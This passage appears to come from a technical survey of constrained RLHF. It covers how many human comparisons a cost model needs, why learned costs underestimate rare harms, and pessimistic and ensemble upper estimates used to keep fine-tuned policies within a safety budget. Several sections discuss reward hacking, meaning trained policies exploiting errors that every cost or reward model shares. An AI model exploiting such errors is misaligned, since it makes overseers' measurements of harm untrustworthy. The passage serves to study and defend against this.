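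For control tasks, Li and colleagues use a threshold run whose true total cost equals the budget and whose learned cost is 0. The probability that a person labels a run τ safe is then σ(−Ĉ(τ)). Nobody has to state the budget as a number, but annotators must be able to tell whether the total harm in a run is too high.

The remaining option asks nothing more of annotators. Instead of limiting the cost itself, a designer can limit how far it rises above the reference policy's cost:

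J_ĉ(π) − J_ĉ(π₀) ≤ Δ.

If both policies receive the same distribution of prompts, k(x) cancels from the difference in their expected costs. In the two-prompt example, a reference policy that chooses between cautious and detailed answers at random has a mean cost of −0.75 under model A and −1.75 under model B. Always giving the detailed answer raises the mean cost by 1.25 under both models.

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, stress that this relative constraint differs from an absolute one. It guarantees safety only if the reference policy is already safe. Human reviewers judged 53 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses to Dai and colleagues' evaluation prompts to be harmful, so a guarantee of doing no worse than that model would offer little protection. Engineers can recover an absolute bound by having people measure the reference policy's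 cost directly. If that cost is 5 and the new policy adds at most 3, the total is at most 8, provided both numbers are on the same scale.

### Correct order and correct labels do not determine the mean

Suppose nine runs in ten have a true cost of 4 and the tenth has a true cost of 80. The mean is 11.6, above the budget of 10. A cost model that predicts 4 for the ordinary runs and 30 for the bad ones ranks every pair correctly and puts each run on the correct side of 10, but the mean of its predictions is 6.6, which is under the budget.

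More comparisons between good and bad runs wouldn't expose the error. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would choose the worse run less than once in 100 billion comparisons at a difference of 26, and even less often at 76. The problem also arises at much smaller differences in practice. At a difference of 10, the model predicts about one wrong choice in 22,000, so 10,000 comparisons would more likely than not contain none, just as they would at a difference of 20. Runs of intermediate severity can help, because people can compare runs that are close in severity and the differences can be added up. But the data must contain such runs, and the worst outcomes are usually the rarest.

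Li and colleagues make the same point about ranking and expected cost, and argue that the error tends to be an underestimate because true costs usually have a heavy upper tail. The usual tests of a cost model measure ranking and classification accuracy, and they cannot detect this error because a model that scored 100 per cent on both could still get the mean wrong. Dai and colleagues report that their model ranked between 70 and 76 per cent of test pairs correctly and classified between 85 and 96 per cent of responses correctly.

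Correct classification is enough to fix the absolute level of cost when the cost is 1 for a harmful event and 0 otherwise. Classification errors then become errors in cost. If a policy spends 12 per cent of its time on harmful state-action pairs and the classifier misses one in five of them, the learned cost is 9.6 per 100 steps and the true cost is 12.

### When people do not choose as the model assumes

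If annotators click at random 10 per cent of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, but engineers fit the plain Bradley–Terry model, a true cost difference of 1 becomes a learned difference of 0.89, and a true difference of 6 becomes 2.9. No learned difference can exceed 2.94, because the random clicks cap agreement at 95 per cent. Random clicks therefore shrink the learned cost of severe harms far more than that of mild ones.

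This can change whether a policy appears to meet its budget, even with safe-or-unsafe labels. Suppose 80 per cent of responses have a true cost of −1 and 20 per cent have a true cost of 6, so the mean is 0.4. If annotators label responses with the same carelessness, the learned costs are −0.89 and 2.9, and their mean is −0.13. The learned costs have the right signs and order, but the policy now appears to meet a budget of 0. Skalse and colleagues caution that their results on what comparisons reveal depend heavily on the exact form of the noise.

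Real disagreement has a similar effect. As Fang and colleagues explain, a standard model can represent a split vote only by moving the two scores closer together. For example, if 40 per cent of annotators recognise a dangerous drug interaction in response A and put its cost 10 above B's, while the other 60 per cent miss it and put A's cost 3 below B's, the average judgement is that A is worse by 2.2. But annotators pick A as the more harmful response only 43 per cent of the time, so the fitted model puts A's cost 0.29 below B's. The common practice of replacing split votes with the majority's answer would make this worse, because it would record a unanimous verdict that B is more harmful.

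*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) studies preferences from people who have different goals but share a dislike of unsafe behaviour. It models this dislike as a penalty K for each unsafe step. If K exceeds twice the run length multiplied by the largest personal preference at any step, everyone prefers any safe run to any unsafe one, and a reward model learned from unlimited data ranks them the same way. For runs of 100 steps and personal preferences of at most 0.1 per step, this threshold is 20. With a smaller penalty, someone in a hurry may prefer a fast run with one unsafe step to a slow, safe one.

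They also prove that a large enough group can impose its whole ordering on the learned score. The share of the data it needs depends on how far apart it ranks the runs that people disagree about. With 100 possible runs, the theorem requires just over 66 per cent if the group places at least 49 others between the two runs in every disputed pair, and more than 99 per cent if it ranks the runs in any disputed pair next to each other.

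In two simulated control tasks, Lin and Brown had one group supply ten times as much data as the others. The learned reward still ranked safe runs above unsafe ones, but it also gave higher scores to runs that suited the majority's goals. In a cost model, the same bias would raise or lower a policy's estimated cost depending on whose goals it served, even if its harm stayed the same.

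## How many comparisons does a given error bound take?

In the standard theory, the number of comparisons needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the largest error allowed on any input, and exponentially with the range of the costs. The proven bounds require tens of millions of comparisons to reach ε = 0.02, even for a model with ten features and a narrow range of costs. They give no usable number for a neural network trained end to end.

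### The linear case

Most later work builds on a result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They study rewards, but the argument works for costs too. Describe each prompt x and response a by a vector φ(x,a) of d features, with length at most 1, and suppose that the true cost is a weighted sum of the features:

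c(x,a) = θ\*·φ(x,a), where the weight vector θ\* has length at most W.

Costs then lie between −W and W. For a language model, φ is usually the output of a pretrained network without its last layer, so only the weights have to be learned.

Let Δᵢ be the first response's features minus the second's in comparison i, for i from 1 to N. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator judges the first response more harmful with probability σ(θ\*·Δᵢ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ is the weight vector of length at most W that makes the recorded choices most probable, and the learned cost is ĉ(x,a) = θ̂·φ(x,a).

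How precisely the data determine θ\* in some direction depends on how much the compared responses differ in that direction. The matrix

S = (Δ₁Δ₁ᵀ + … + Δ_NΔ_Nᵀ)/N

records this, because vᵀSv is the average of (v·Δᵢ)² for any vector v. Zhu and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√((θ̂ − θ\*)ᵀ S (θ̂ − θ\*)) ≤ β, where β = C₀ · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (κ²N)).

Here C₀ is a constant and κ is a curvature factor, explained below and unrelated to the annotators' consistency, which κ denoted earlier. The weight vectors that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid around θ̂ that is narrow in directions where the compared responses differ a lot and long where they differ little.

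The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a bound on the error for each input:

|ĉ(x,a) − c(x,a)| = |(θ̂ − θ\*)·φ(x,a)| ≤ β · √(φᵀS⁻¹φ) ≤ β/√m,

where m is the smallest eigenvalue of S, the mean squared difference in the direction that varies least. Since β/√m covers every input, it can serve as the uniform error ε. Solving for N gives

N ≥ C₀² · (d + log(1/δ)) / (κ² · m · ε²).

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons. The number of features, d, affects N both directly and through m. Latham and Moharrami show that m is at most about 2/d when annotators compare two independent responses from the reference policy, so N grows at least as fast as d² in that case.

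Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the cost, and the linear model fixes it only by assumption. If φ contains a feature that depends only on the prompt, that feature is the same for both responses in a pair, so m = 0 and the bound is infinite. Safe RLHF's safe-or-unsafe labels help because each acts as a comparison with cost 0 and so contributes φ itself instead of a difference in φ.

### Why near-certain choices carry little information

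The curvature factor is

κ = 1/(2 + e^(2W) + e^(−2W)).

This is the smallest slope of σ(z) over all cost differences z that the model allows, which run from −2W to 2W. The slope measures how much the annotators' choices change with the cost difference. If the difference rises from 0 to 0.1, the share who pick the costlier response rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent, but a rise from 6 to 6.1 only moves the share from 99.75 to 99.78 per cent, which takes a very large number of answers to detect.

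κ is 0.105 for W = 1 and 0.0025 for W = 3. Since N scales with 1/κ², the same error bound takes about 1,800 times as many comparisons for W = 3 as for W = 1.

Part of this increase comes from the proof. Suppose annotators compare the same two responses repeatedly to estimate the cost difference with a standard error of 0.02. They need about 24,000 comparisons if the true difference is 2 and about a million if it is 6. The ratio is 43, which is the ratio of the slopes and not of their squares. Adding two responses spaced evenly between the extremes reduces the million to about 214,000, because annotators can then estimate the full difference of 6 by comparing neighbours that differ by 2.

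Latham and Moharrami derive a version of the bound whose leading term depends on 1/√κ instead of 1/κ, multiplied by a factor that grows with W. This version improves on the simpler bound only when W exceeds about 3.2. At W = 5, it reduces the required number of comparisons by a factor of about 14.

The range matters even more when people compare clips. If each step costs between 0 and 1, two clips of 20 steps can differ by 20, and the slope at that difference is about 2 in a billion. *Avoiding exp(Rmax) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that existing guarantees become vacuous once the range is moderately large, which is common in language models because one response is often plainly better than another. The paper disproves an earlier conjecture that exponential dependence on the range might be unavoidable, using an algorithm that chooses its own comparisons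 during training. However, the algorithm is designed to find a policy with high reward, which doesn't require an accurate score for every response.

### From a rate to a number

Zhu and colleagues do not say what C₀ is. For d = 10, W = 1, δ = 0.05, m = 0.2 and ε = 0.02, the formula gives 15 million comparisons if C₀ = 1 and 1.5 billion if C₀ = 10. The formula shows how N changes when the problem changes, but an engineer can't use it to decide when to stop collecting data.

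In an appendix, Latham and Moharrami replace C₀ with explicit numbers. Their simpler bound holds for a reward model and a cost model at once, and it requires

N ≥ 2·(d·log 5 + log(12/δ)) / (κ² · m · ε²).

| Problem | Comparisons required |
|---|---|
| d = 10, W = 1, m = 0.2, ε = 0.02 | 49 million |
| Half the error: ε = 0.01 | 196 million |
| Ten times as many features: d = 100, m = 0.02 | 3.8 billion |
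| Wider range of costs: W = 3 | 89 billion |

At four seconds each, 49 million comparisons would take about 54,000 hours. In the robot example with H = 100, that many comparisons would give a margin of 2 on a budget of 10.

The true requirement is probably much lower. If most of the compared responses are close in cost, the usual large-sample approximation gives about 0.9 million comparisons for the top row, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for any particular N.

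On real data, the gap between theory and practice is far wider. Latham and Moharrami fitted linear models with 768 features to about 74,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safety and helpfulness judgements. The longest fitted weight vector had a length of about 116. With W = 116, κ is about 10^−101, and even their refined bound would require more than 10^100 comparisons. The bound must cover score differences of up to 232, although the average scores in the experiment were between −2 and 0. A direct limit on score differences would give a much larger κ, but the designer would need some reason to believe the true costs satisfy it.

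### Harms that the comparisons rarely show

If the compared responses never differ in some feature, S has no inverse. Zhu and colleagues handle this by adding a small number u to every eigenvalue of S and uW² under the square root in β (after multiplying out C₀). In the missing direction, the error bound is then at least

C₀ · √(uW²) / √u = C₀ · W,

however large N is. In Latham and Moharrami's version this floor is 2W, which is the largest possible error anyway. More data of the same kind can't reduce it.

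A rare harm is almost as much of a problem. Suppose one feature is 1 if a response gives instructions for making a weapon and 0 otherwise, and the reference policy gives such instructions once in 2,000 responses. Then only about one random pair in 1,000 differs in this feature, so m is at most about 0.001 instead of 0.2. The requirement in the top row of the table rises 200-fold, to about 10 billion comparisons.

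A bound for one policy can be much smaller than the uniform bound. In the one-step case, Latham and Moharrami show that the error in a policy's expected cost is at most β·√(ψᵀS⁻¹ψ), where ψ is the average of φ over the policy's responses. If the weapon feature is treated as uncorrelated with the others, it adds only about 0.016β when the policy gives weapon instructions as rarely as the reference policy, and about 16β if training raises the share to one half. This is the same coverage problem, but here engineers can calculate the bound from the features alone. Like the uniform bound, it holds for whichever policy training selects.

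### What the count takes for granted

The true cost must belong to the class of models, an assumption called realisability. Suppose a response is harmful only if it recommends two drugs together, so the cost is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Any weighted sum of the two drug features, even with a constant added, is off by at least 0.25 in at least one of the four cases. More comparisons do not reduce that error, which is larger than the entire budget of a language model with a budget of 0.1. Latham and Moharrami note that any bound for a misspecified model has to include this approximation error.

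The comparisons must also be independent. When engineers split a ranking of several responses into pairs, the resulting comparisons depend on one another. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for this practice in which N is the number of rankings, not pairs. They also show that, with enough data, fitting the whole ranking at once is more precise than splitting it.

Finally, φ must be fixed before anyone looks at the comparisons. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their example, OpenAI's InstructGPT language model, also adjusted its features while learning the reward. Freezing the features satisfies this condition but makes realisability less plausible, because a pretrained network's features may not capture what makes a response harmful.

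### Beyond linear models

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* does not assume that the reward is linear. Its method keeps every reward model in a chosen class whose likelihood on the data is close to the maximum. If the true reward is in the class, then with high probability it is kept, and every model kept predicts reward differences well on average over the data. The bound replaces d with the logarithm of the class's bracketing number, which is roughly the number of distinguishable models in the class. For linear models this logarithm is about d times a logarithmic factor, so the bound is only slightly looser than the linear one.

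Such bounds often contain an unspecified constant too, as in *LEASE* (2024). *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) specifies the constant. For a class of M models with rewards between 0 and 1, it bounds the sum of the squared errors in the predicted reward differences by 2e·log(M/δ), or about 5.4·log(M/δ). This constant looks too small. The usual proof bounds the sum of the squared errors in the choice probabilities by 2·log(M/δ), and the error in a reward difference can be about 5.1 times the error in the probability, which makes the constant about 2 × 5.1², or 52.

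With a constant of 52, a root-mean-square error of 0.02 takes about 15 million comparisons for a model with ten 16-bit weights and about 1.4 quadrillion for a network with a billion such weights. This limits only the average error on pairs like those in the data, so the designer would still have to multiply the error bound by a coverage factor.

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the true reward is smooth, but doesn't require it to be in the network's class. Its bound on the mean squared error shrinks like N^(−k/(d+2k)), where k measures the smoothness and d is now the number of inputs. With ten inputs and k = 1, halving the bound on the root-mean-square error takes about 17 million (4^12) times as many comparisons.

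Luo and colleagues also prove that a policy improves faster with more data when annotators clearly prefer the best response. This result doesn't help with a cost budget, which depends on how much worse a response is, not only on which response is worse.

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error in the parameters of a smooth nonlinear model without limiting the complexity of the model class. The bound goes to zero like √(d/N), where d is the number of parameters, whereas Zhu and colleagues' extension to nonlinear models leaves an error that never vanishes. In the linear case the bound's constants are explicit, and using them lowers the figure in the top row of the table from 49 million to 33 million.

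For nonlinear models, Chen and colleagues replace Δᵢ with the gradient of the predicted reward difference with respect to the parameters. One version of the theorem evaluates the gradients at the learned parameters, so engineers can in principle compute the bound. This version also requires bounds on several of the model's derivatives and, crucially, m > 0.

That last condition rules out most neural networks. m is always 0 when there are fewer comparisons than parameters, so a network with a billion parameters needs at least a billion comparisons before the theorem applies. In a network with ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise), m is 0 for every dataset, because one can double the weights into a unit and halve the weights out of it without changing any prediction. The transformers behind current language models have similar redundancies. Such networks may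 still predict accurately, but a bound on the parameters can't show that they do.

### Choosing what to label

All these counts apply when engineers fix the pairs in advance. They can often need fewer comparisons if they choose each pair based on the earlier ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the two responses whose feature difference Δ has the largest ΔᵀS⁻¹Δ, the one that the data cover worst. In the weapon example, annotators would see many pairs that differ in the rare feature instead of one in 1,000.

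Chen and colleagues tested a similar rule in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using a reward model with 84 parameters and labels generated from the simulator's reward. After 100 comparisons, the model predicted 73 per cent of preferences correctly. Another 50 samples raised this to 77 per cent when chosen at random and to 96 per cent when chosen by their rule. The gain is large, but the model was tiny and the labels contained no human error.

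Engineers can need even fewer queries if they don't try to learn the cost everywhere. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) considers a designer who has a finite list of options, such as controllers for a car, and knows how well each performs but not whether people find it acceptable. The designer tries out options, gets a noisy judgement of the cost of each one tried, and wants to find the best-performing option whose cost is within the limit.

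Their algorithm, ACOL, keeps a confidence interval for each option's cost. It discards options that are almost certainly over the limit or that perform worse than one already known to be acceptable. It then asks about whatever most reduces the uncertainty among the rest, and stops when nothing is left to decide. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with d divided by the squared distance between the limit and the cost closest to it. An option that is far over the limit needs only a rough estimate. In a synthetic test, adding features irrelevant to the decision increased the number of queries for random querying but not for ACOL.

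In a driving simulation, ACOL needed about 100,000 judgements to guarantee that it had found the best acceptable controller. When Lindner and colleagues narrowed the confidence intervals by hand, about 1,000 were enough, and the answer was still right in every run as long as the intervals weren't too narrow. They could check this because they knew the simulated preferences, but a designer who doesn't know the true cost can't tell how far the intervals can be narrowed before the answer becomes unreliable.

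Standard confidence intervals are also wider when the choice of each question depends on earlier answers. Lindner and colleagues report a factor of about √d, which means d times as many queries for the same width. ACOL avoids this by fixing the questions in batches and discarding the answers from earlier batches. The judgements in this study were noisy readings of a single option's cost, so its query counts don't carry over directly to pairwise comparisons.

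Labelling the current policy's responses focuses the labels on errors that have emerged in training. Suppose a kind of harmful response makes up 0.1 per cent of the reference policy's output and 10 per cent of the trained policy's. Exactly one response in a random pair is harmful in this way 0.2 per cent of the time under the reference policy and 18 per cent under the trained one, so each comparison is about 90 times as informative about that harm under the trained policy. But if the trained policy always responds in the harmful way, comparing its responses with one another gives no information about the harm. Pairing each of them with a response from the reference policy solves this, because almost every pair then contains one harmful response and one without that harm.

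New labels go out of date as training moves the policy again. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a cheaper alternative, reweighting the old comparisons by how likely the current policy is to produce them. If the current policy has the same chi-squared divergence (χ²) from the old one on every prompt, and both responses in each pair came from the old policy, the weights reduce the effective number of comparisons by a factor of about (1 + χ²)². For example, 100,000 old comparisons count as about 25,000 when χ² = 1 and about 1,000 when χ² = 9.

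## Can training against an upper estimate of the cost absorb the error?

Training against an upper estimate absorbs the model's error if the estimate is at least as high as the true cost wherever the policy goes. The method, known as pessimism, adds an allowance u(s,a) ≥ 0 to the learned cost of each state-action pair and trains the policy to keep the expected total of ĉ + u within the budget. If c(s,a) ≤ ĉ(s,a) + u(s,a) at every pair, any policy that meets this constraint satisfies

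J_c(π) = H · E_ν[c(s,a)]

≤ H · E_ν[ĉ(s,a) + u(s,a)]

≤ b.

The first line is the occupancy formula, the second uses the assumption about u, and the third is the constraint. Like the uniform bound, this bound holds for whichever policy training selects, so exploiting errors in ĉ can't push a policy's expected cost over the budget.

If u is the same number ε everywhere, the method is equivalent to tightening the budget by εH. Its advantage comes from making the allowance large only where data are thin. In the delivery robot example, the model predicts no cost for crossing the loading bay, when the true cost is 1 per step. The data contain plenty of cautious and fast movement, so an allowance of 0.005 is enough there, but the bay needs an allowance of 1. Fast movement then has an upper estimate of 0.105 per step, and the best policy moves fast 94 per cent of the time and cautiously the rest.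 It earns 58.75 out of a possible 60, never enters the bay, and has a true cost of 9.5. A uniform margin would have to allow for an error of 1 at every step, which would subtract 100 from a budget of 10.

Pessimism also makes single-policy coverage useful for safety. Write U(π) = H · E_ν[u] for the total allowance along a policy's runs, and suppose that u covers the error in both directions. The upper estimate for a policy then exceeds its true cost by at most 2U(π). Mixing the best policy π\* with a policy π_s that has slack ρ, as in the uniform case, shows that pessimism loses at most a share

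2U(π\*) / (ρ + 2U(π\*) − 2U(π_s))

of the reward gap between them, as long as 2U(π_s) is no more than ρ. Allowances on pairs that neither policy visits don't appear in the formula, however large they are. With ρ = 8 and both totals at 0.5, the share is 12.5 per cent, or 2.5 units of reward for the robot. The data therefore have to cover only one good policy and one safe one, and the allowance keeps training away from the rest.

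### One misleading comparison

For linear cost models, the confidence ellipsoid from the previous section provides an allowance with a proof:

u(x,a) = β · √(φᵀS⁻¹φ).

Here φ is the response's feature vector, S measures how much the compared responses differ in each direction, and β limits the distance between the learned and true weights. The allowance covers the error with high probability if that section's assumptions hold and the constant in β is known.

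Zhu and colleagues give an example, with four responses that have two features each, in which the plain estimate fails and the pessimistic one succeeds. Their example concerns rewards, but changing the signs makes it about costs.

| Response | Features | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 0.9 |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | −0.1 |

Annotators compare A with B in all but one of n comparisons. In the remaining one, they compare B with C and wrongly judge C more harmful 27 per cent of the time. When that happens, the most probable model gives the first feature the lowest weight allowed, about −1.4. A then has a learned cost of about −1.5, and a policy that minimises the learned cost chooses A over D, the best response. More comparisons of A with B don't help, because both have the first feature.

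Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss stays above 0.1 for any number of comparisons above 500. When the number is large, the loss is about 0.27, because there is a 27 per cent chance of an error that raises the cost by 1.

The pessimistic policy avoids the mistake because the allowance for A and B never shrinks. β falls like 1/√n, but only one of the n comparisons varies the first feature, which multiplies the allowance by √n. The upper estimates for A and B stay at about 1.4, the highest value the limit on the weights permits. The allowance for D shrinks because nearly every comparison varies its only feature. With high probability, the pessimistic policy chooses C or D, and its loss falls towards zero like 1/√n. The same thing happens with a budget of 0.5, because A meets the budget under the plain estimate but exceeds it under the upper one.

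Their algorithm applies the worst plausible weights to a policy's average features, instead of adding an allowance for each response. This can be much less conservative. Suppose a policy mixes two responses equally, with values of +1 and −1 for a feature that the data barely cover, and each response on its own needs an allowance of 0.5. Changing the feature's weight raises the cost of one response and lowers the cost of the other by the same amount, so the average needs no allowance.

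The algorithm also measures features relative to a fixed vector v, often the most common one in the data. This doesn't change which policy is best, but a budget would then limit only the cost relative to v. Engineers can therefore use pessimism to enforce an absolute budget only if they also fix the zero point of the cost scale, for instance with safe-or-unsafe labels.

### The worst model that fits the data

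The same idea works for nonlinear models. The upper estimate for each response is the highest cost predicted by any of the models in a chosen class that fit the data well enough. When the class is linear and the weights that fit form an ellipsoid, this gives exactly the allowance above.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) analyse training against an upper estimate of the cost for writing assistants in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. When a user corrects a draft, the size of the correction serves as the draft's cost. They fit a cost model to these costs, keep every model in the same class whose predictions on the recorded drafts are close to the fitted model's, and train against the highest prediction among the models kept. If the class contains the true cost function, then with high probability the models kept include it, and the highest prediction is at least the true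 cost for every draft.

The number of examples required grows with the complexity of the class and with 1 + χ², where χ² measures how far the best policy is from the reference policy that generated the drafts. The data need to cover only the best policy. The guarantee applies to the expected cost plus a KL penalty, not to a separate cost budget. The method also needs numerical costs rather than comparisons.

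Finding the highest prediction requires searching a class of networks for the one that fits the data and predicts the most harm, and repeating the search for every new response. Misra and colleagues call this computationally impractical in general and leave the method out of their experiments. Zhu and colleagues likewise offer only heuristics for neural networks, including the familiar penalty for moving away from the original policy.

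### Disagreement within an ensemble

In practice, engineers usually get the upper estimate from an ensemble. They train several cost models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then use the average prediction plus a multiple of the spread, or the highest prediction. They hope this estimate is high enough to cover the error, but nothing guarantees that it is.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain what the spread misses. Each member's error has a part that all members share and a part of its own. Averaging reduces only the members' own parts, and the spread measures only those parts. If J members have errors with standard deviation σ and an average correlation r between them, then

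variance of the average prediction's error = σ² · (1 + (J−1)r)/J

expected squared spread = σ² · (J−1)(1−r)/J.

The two always add up to σ², so for members of a given accuracy, the spread is smallest when the ensemble's error is largest. The table shows this for four members with σ = 0.1, using square roots to put both quantities in units of cost.

| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average | Typical spread |
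|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.087 |
| 0.56 | 0.082 | 0.058 |
| 0.9 | 0.096 | 0.027 |

The middle row roughly matches what Afrin and Shihab measured. In their test, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. The true correlation may be lower, because they measured errors against another learned model, and they prove that independent noise in such a reference model looks like shared error.

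No calculation using only the ensemble members' predictions can detect an error they all share. If the true cost of some responses were higher by 1 and every member's prediction stayed the same, their spread would not change. In the rare region, where the true cost is 1, an ensemble whose members all predict 0 has no spread, so it gets no allowance.

Members trained on the same labels are likely to share errors of this kind. If annotators overlook a dangerous drug interaction, every model fitted to their answers will miss it too. Shared pretraining has a similar effect. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares ensembles whose members were pretrained with different random seeds to ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. According to Afrin and Shihab, varying the pretraining seed made ensembles more useful, but training could still exploit errors that all members shared.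 Separate pretraining can't correct a mistake in the labels.

The evidence that pessimistic ensembles choose better responses is weak. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to select from 32 candidate answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. They picked a correct answer about 11 per cent of the time when they used the lowest score (the pessimistic choice for a reward) or subtracted a penalty for disagreement, and 10 per cent of the time when they used the plain average. This difference is well within the noise, and the test could detect only large differences because the small language model that wrote the answers rarely got one right. Afrin and Shihab also cite a 2022 finding by Gleave and Irving that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error.

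### Penalising what the data do not contain

Another approach is to raise the estimated cost of anything that doesn't resemble the data. Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, do this for control tasks with a fixed dataset. They train a generative network to imitate the recorded state-action pairs, then perturb its samples to produce new pairs. A classifier picks out those that are unsafe or outside the data. For these pairs, training raises the output of the cost critic, a network that estimates the total future cost of an action, and lowers the estimate of future reward.

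Tao and colleagues say they prove this estimation valid. But their dataset records the true cost of each step, so the critic mainly has to predict what happens after an unfamiliar action. With a learned cost, the penalty would also have to cover the error of ĉ. If the cost of a step lies between 0 and 1, assigning a cost of 1 to every unfamiliar pair is enough, provided that the classifier recognises all of them.

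This kind of penalty does not account for errors inside the data, such as those in the rare region, because a correct classifier would label that region as familiar.

### Safe exploration with a fallback policy

A robot that learns by acting in the real world has to stay safe before its models are accurate. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SOOPER, an algorithm that uses pessimism. SOOPER starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or old data and assumes this policy is safe. It learns a model of the dynamics from the robot's experience and estimates how uncertain that model is.

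The ideal upper estimate would be the highest total cost of the cautious policy under any dynamics that fit the data. Since that is intractable, Wendl and colleagues simulate the policy in the best-fitting model and add a multiple of the model's uncertainty to the cost of each step. They prove that the result is at least as high as the ideal estimate. At each step t of a real run, SOOPER then computes

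cost so far + γᵗ · (upper estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and following the cautious policy afterwards).

The robot takes the proposed action if the discounted cost so far plus the discounted upper estimate of the remaining cost is below the budget. Otherwise the cautious policy acts. For example, suppose a car with γ = 0.99 and a budget of 10 has incurred a discounted cost of 6 after 50 steps. If the upper estimate is 5, discounting it by 0.99^50 gives a sum of about 9, and the car goes ahead. If the estimate is 8, the sum is about 10.8, and the cautious policy takes over.

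Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode of learning. The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian, that the dynamics are smooth with known limits, and that the uncertainty estimates are correct. It also requires adding a very large multiple of the uncertainty about the next state to the estimated cost of each step. With γ = 0.99, costs of at most 1 per step, four state variables, noise of standard deviation 0.1 and a calibration factor of 2, the formula gives a multiple of 5,940, so an uncertainty of only 0.0001 adds 0.59 to the estimated cost of a step.

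The practical version of the method estimates uncertainty from the spread of an ensemble of neural networks, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to its allowance. The method still met the constraint throughout learning in all five simulated tasks with mismatched dynamics. On a real remote-controlled race car, it stayed within the limit in all five training runs and ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy.

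The theorem treats only the dynamics as uncertain. It assumes the cost function is known, so "cost so far" is the true cost of the steps already taken. A cost model trained on preferences only estimates both. If a robot using ĉ enters the rare region, its recorded cost stays at 0 while the true cost climbs towards 100, and the cautious policy never takes over. The dynamics also get easier to learn as the robot moves, because its sensors measure each new state. They don't measure harm, so the robot could finish thousands of episodes without discovering that ĉ was too low.

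Replacing c with the upper estimate ĉ + u throughout the rule would restore the guarantee if u were at least as large as the error. The designer would also need evidence that the cautious policy is safe under the true cost, not just under ĉ.

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a fallback action without a model of the dynamics. Each state includes the remaining cost budget, and a critic estimates the lowest total cost achievable after each action. If the proposed behaviour would exceed this budget, the algorithm sometimes substitutes the action with the lowest estimate. For example, if 10 units remain, the proposal needs 12 and the fallback needs 4, the algorithm uses the fallback a quarter of the time, which lowers the expected cost to 10.

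Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report a bound on the expected cost during training that depends only on this critic's accuracy. The critic learns from true costs too. If it learned from ĉ instead, a uniform error of ε per step could shift its estimates by a further εH.

### When the allowance is too small or too large

The rare region shows how the size of the allowance affects safety. This example assumes that the policy's behaviour outside the region has zero cost, needs no allowance and earns less reward than time in the region. Training therefore leads the policy to spend as much time in the region as the constraint permits. The budget is 10 and H is 100.

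| Allowance in the region | Upper estimate for staying there all the time | Share of time permitted there | Resulting true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100% | 100 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 50% | 50 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 20% | 20 |
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 10 |

Only an allowance of 1 keeps the true cost within budget. In general, an allowance that doesn't cover the whole error gives

J_c(π) ≤ J_{ĉ+u}(π) + H · E_ν[max(c − ĉ − u, 0)].

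The last term averages the uncovered error over the pairs that the policy visits, which brings back the coverage problem. Engineers might scale an ensemble's spread until it covers the error on 99 per cent of held-out examples. The rare region makes up only 0.1 per cent of those examples, so an allowance of zero there would still pass the test.

Afrin and Shihab propose bounding the variance of an ensemble's error by comparing its scores with two outside measures of true quality whose errors are unrelated. On the mathematics problems, where one measure was an exact check of the answer, they had only 80 pairs of answers, and the bound was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs. Even that bound would apply only to candidates drawn from the distribution they tested, so it would not cover a policy that training had moved away from that distribution.

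An allowance large enough to cover the error can rule out every policy. If u is above 0.1 everywhere, its total over a run of 100 steps exceeds the budget of 10, and even a policy with a learned cost of zero fails the constraint. This can happen with the confidence ellipsoid. Suppose one feature marks the rare region, so it differs in about 0.2 per cent of random pairs, while each of the other features has a mean squared difference of 0.2. The allowance scales with the inverse square root of these numbers, so it is ten times as large for the region's feature as for an ordinary one. If β is large enough to give an allowance of 1 in the region, a response with one ordinary feature gets an allowance of 0.1, which uses up the entire budget over the run.

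A hundred times as many comparisons would cut both allowances tenfold. Ordinary behaviour would then use only 1 unit of the budget, and the theorem would guarantee that the model's error in the region is at most 0.1. Without that much data, engineers can reduce the allowance until some policy qualifies, but the proof no longer applies to the policy they get.

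## What do constrained fine-tuning methods prove about the true cost?

At most, they prove that the true expected cost exceeds the budget by no more than the cost model's error plus an error left over from optimisation. If training misses the learned constraint by ξ, so that J_ĉ(π) = b + ξ, then

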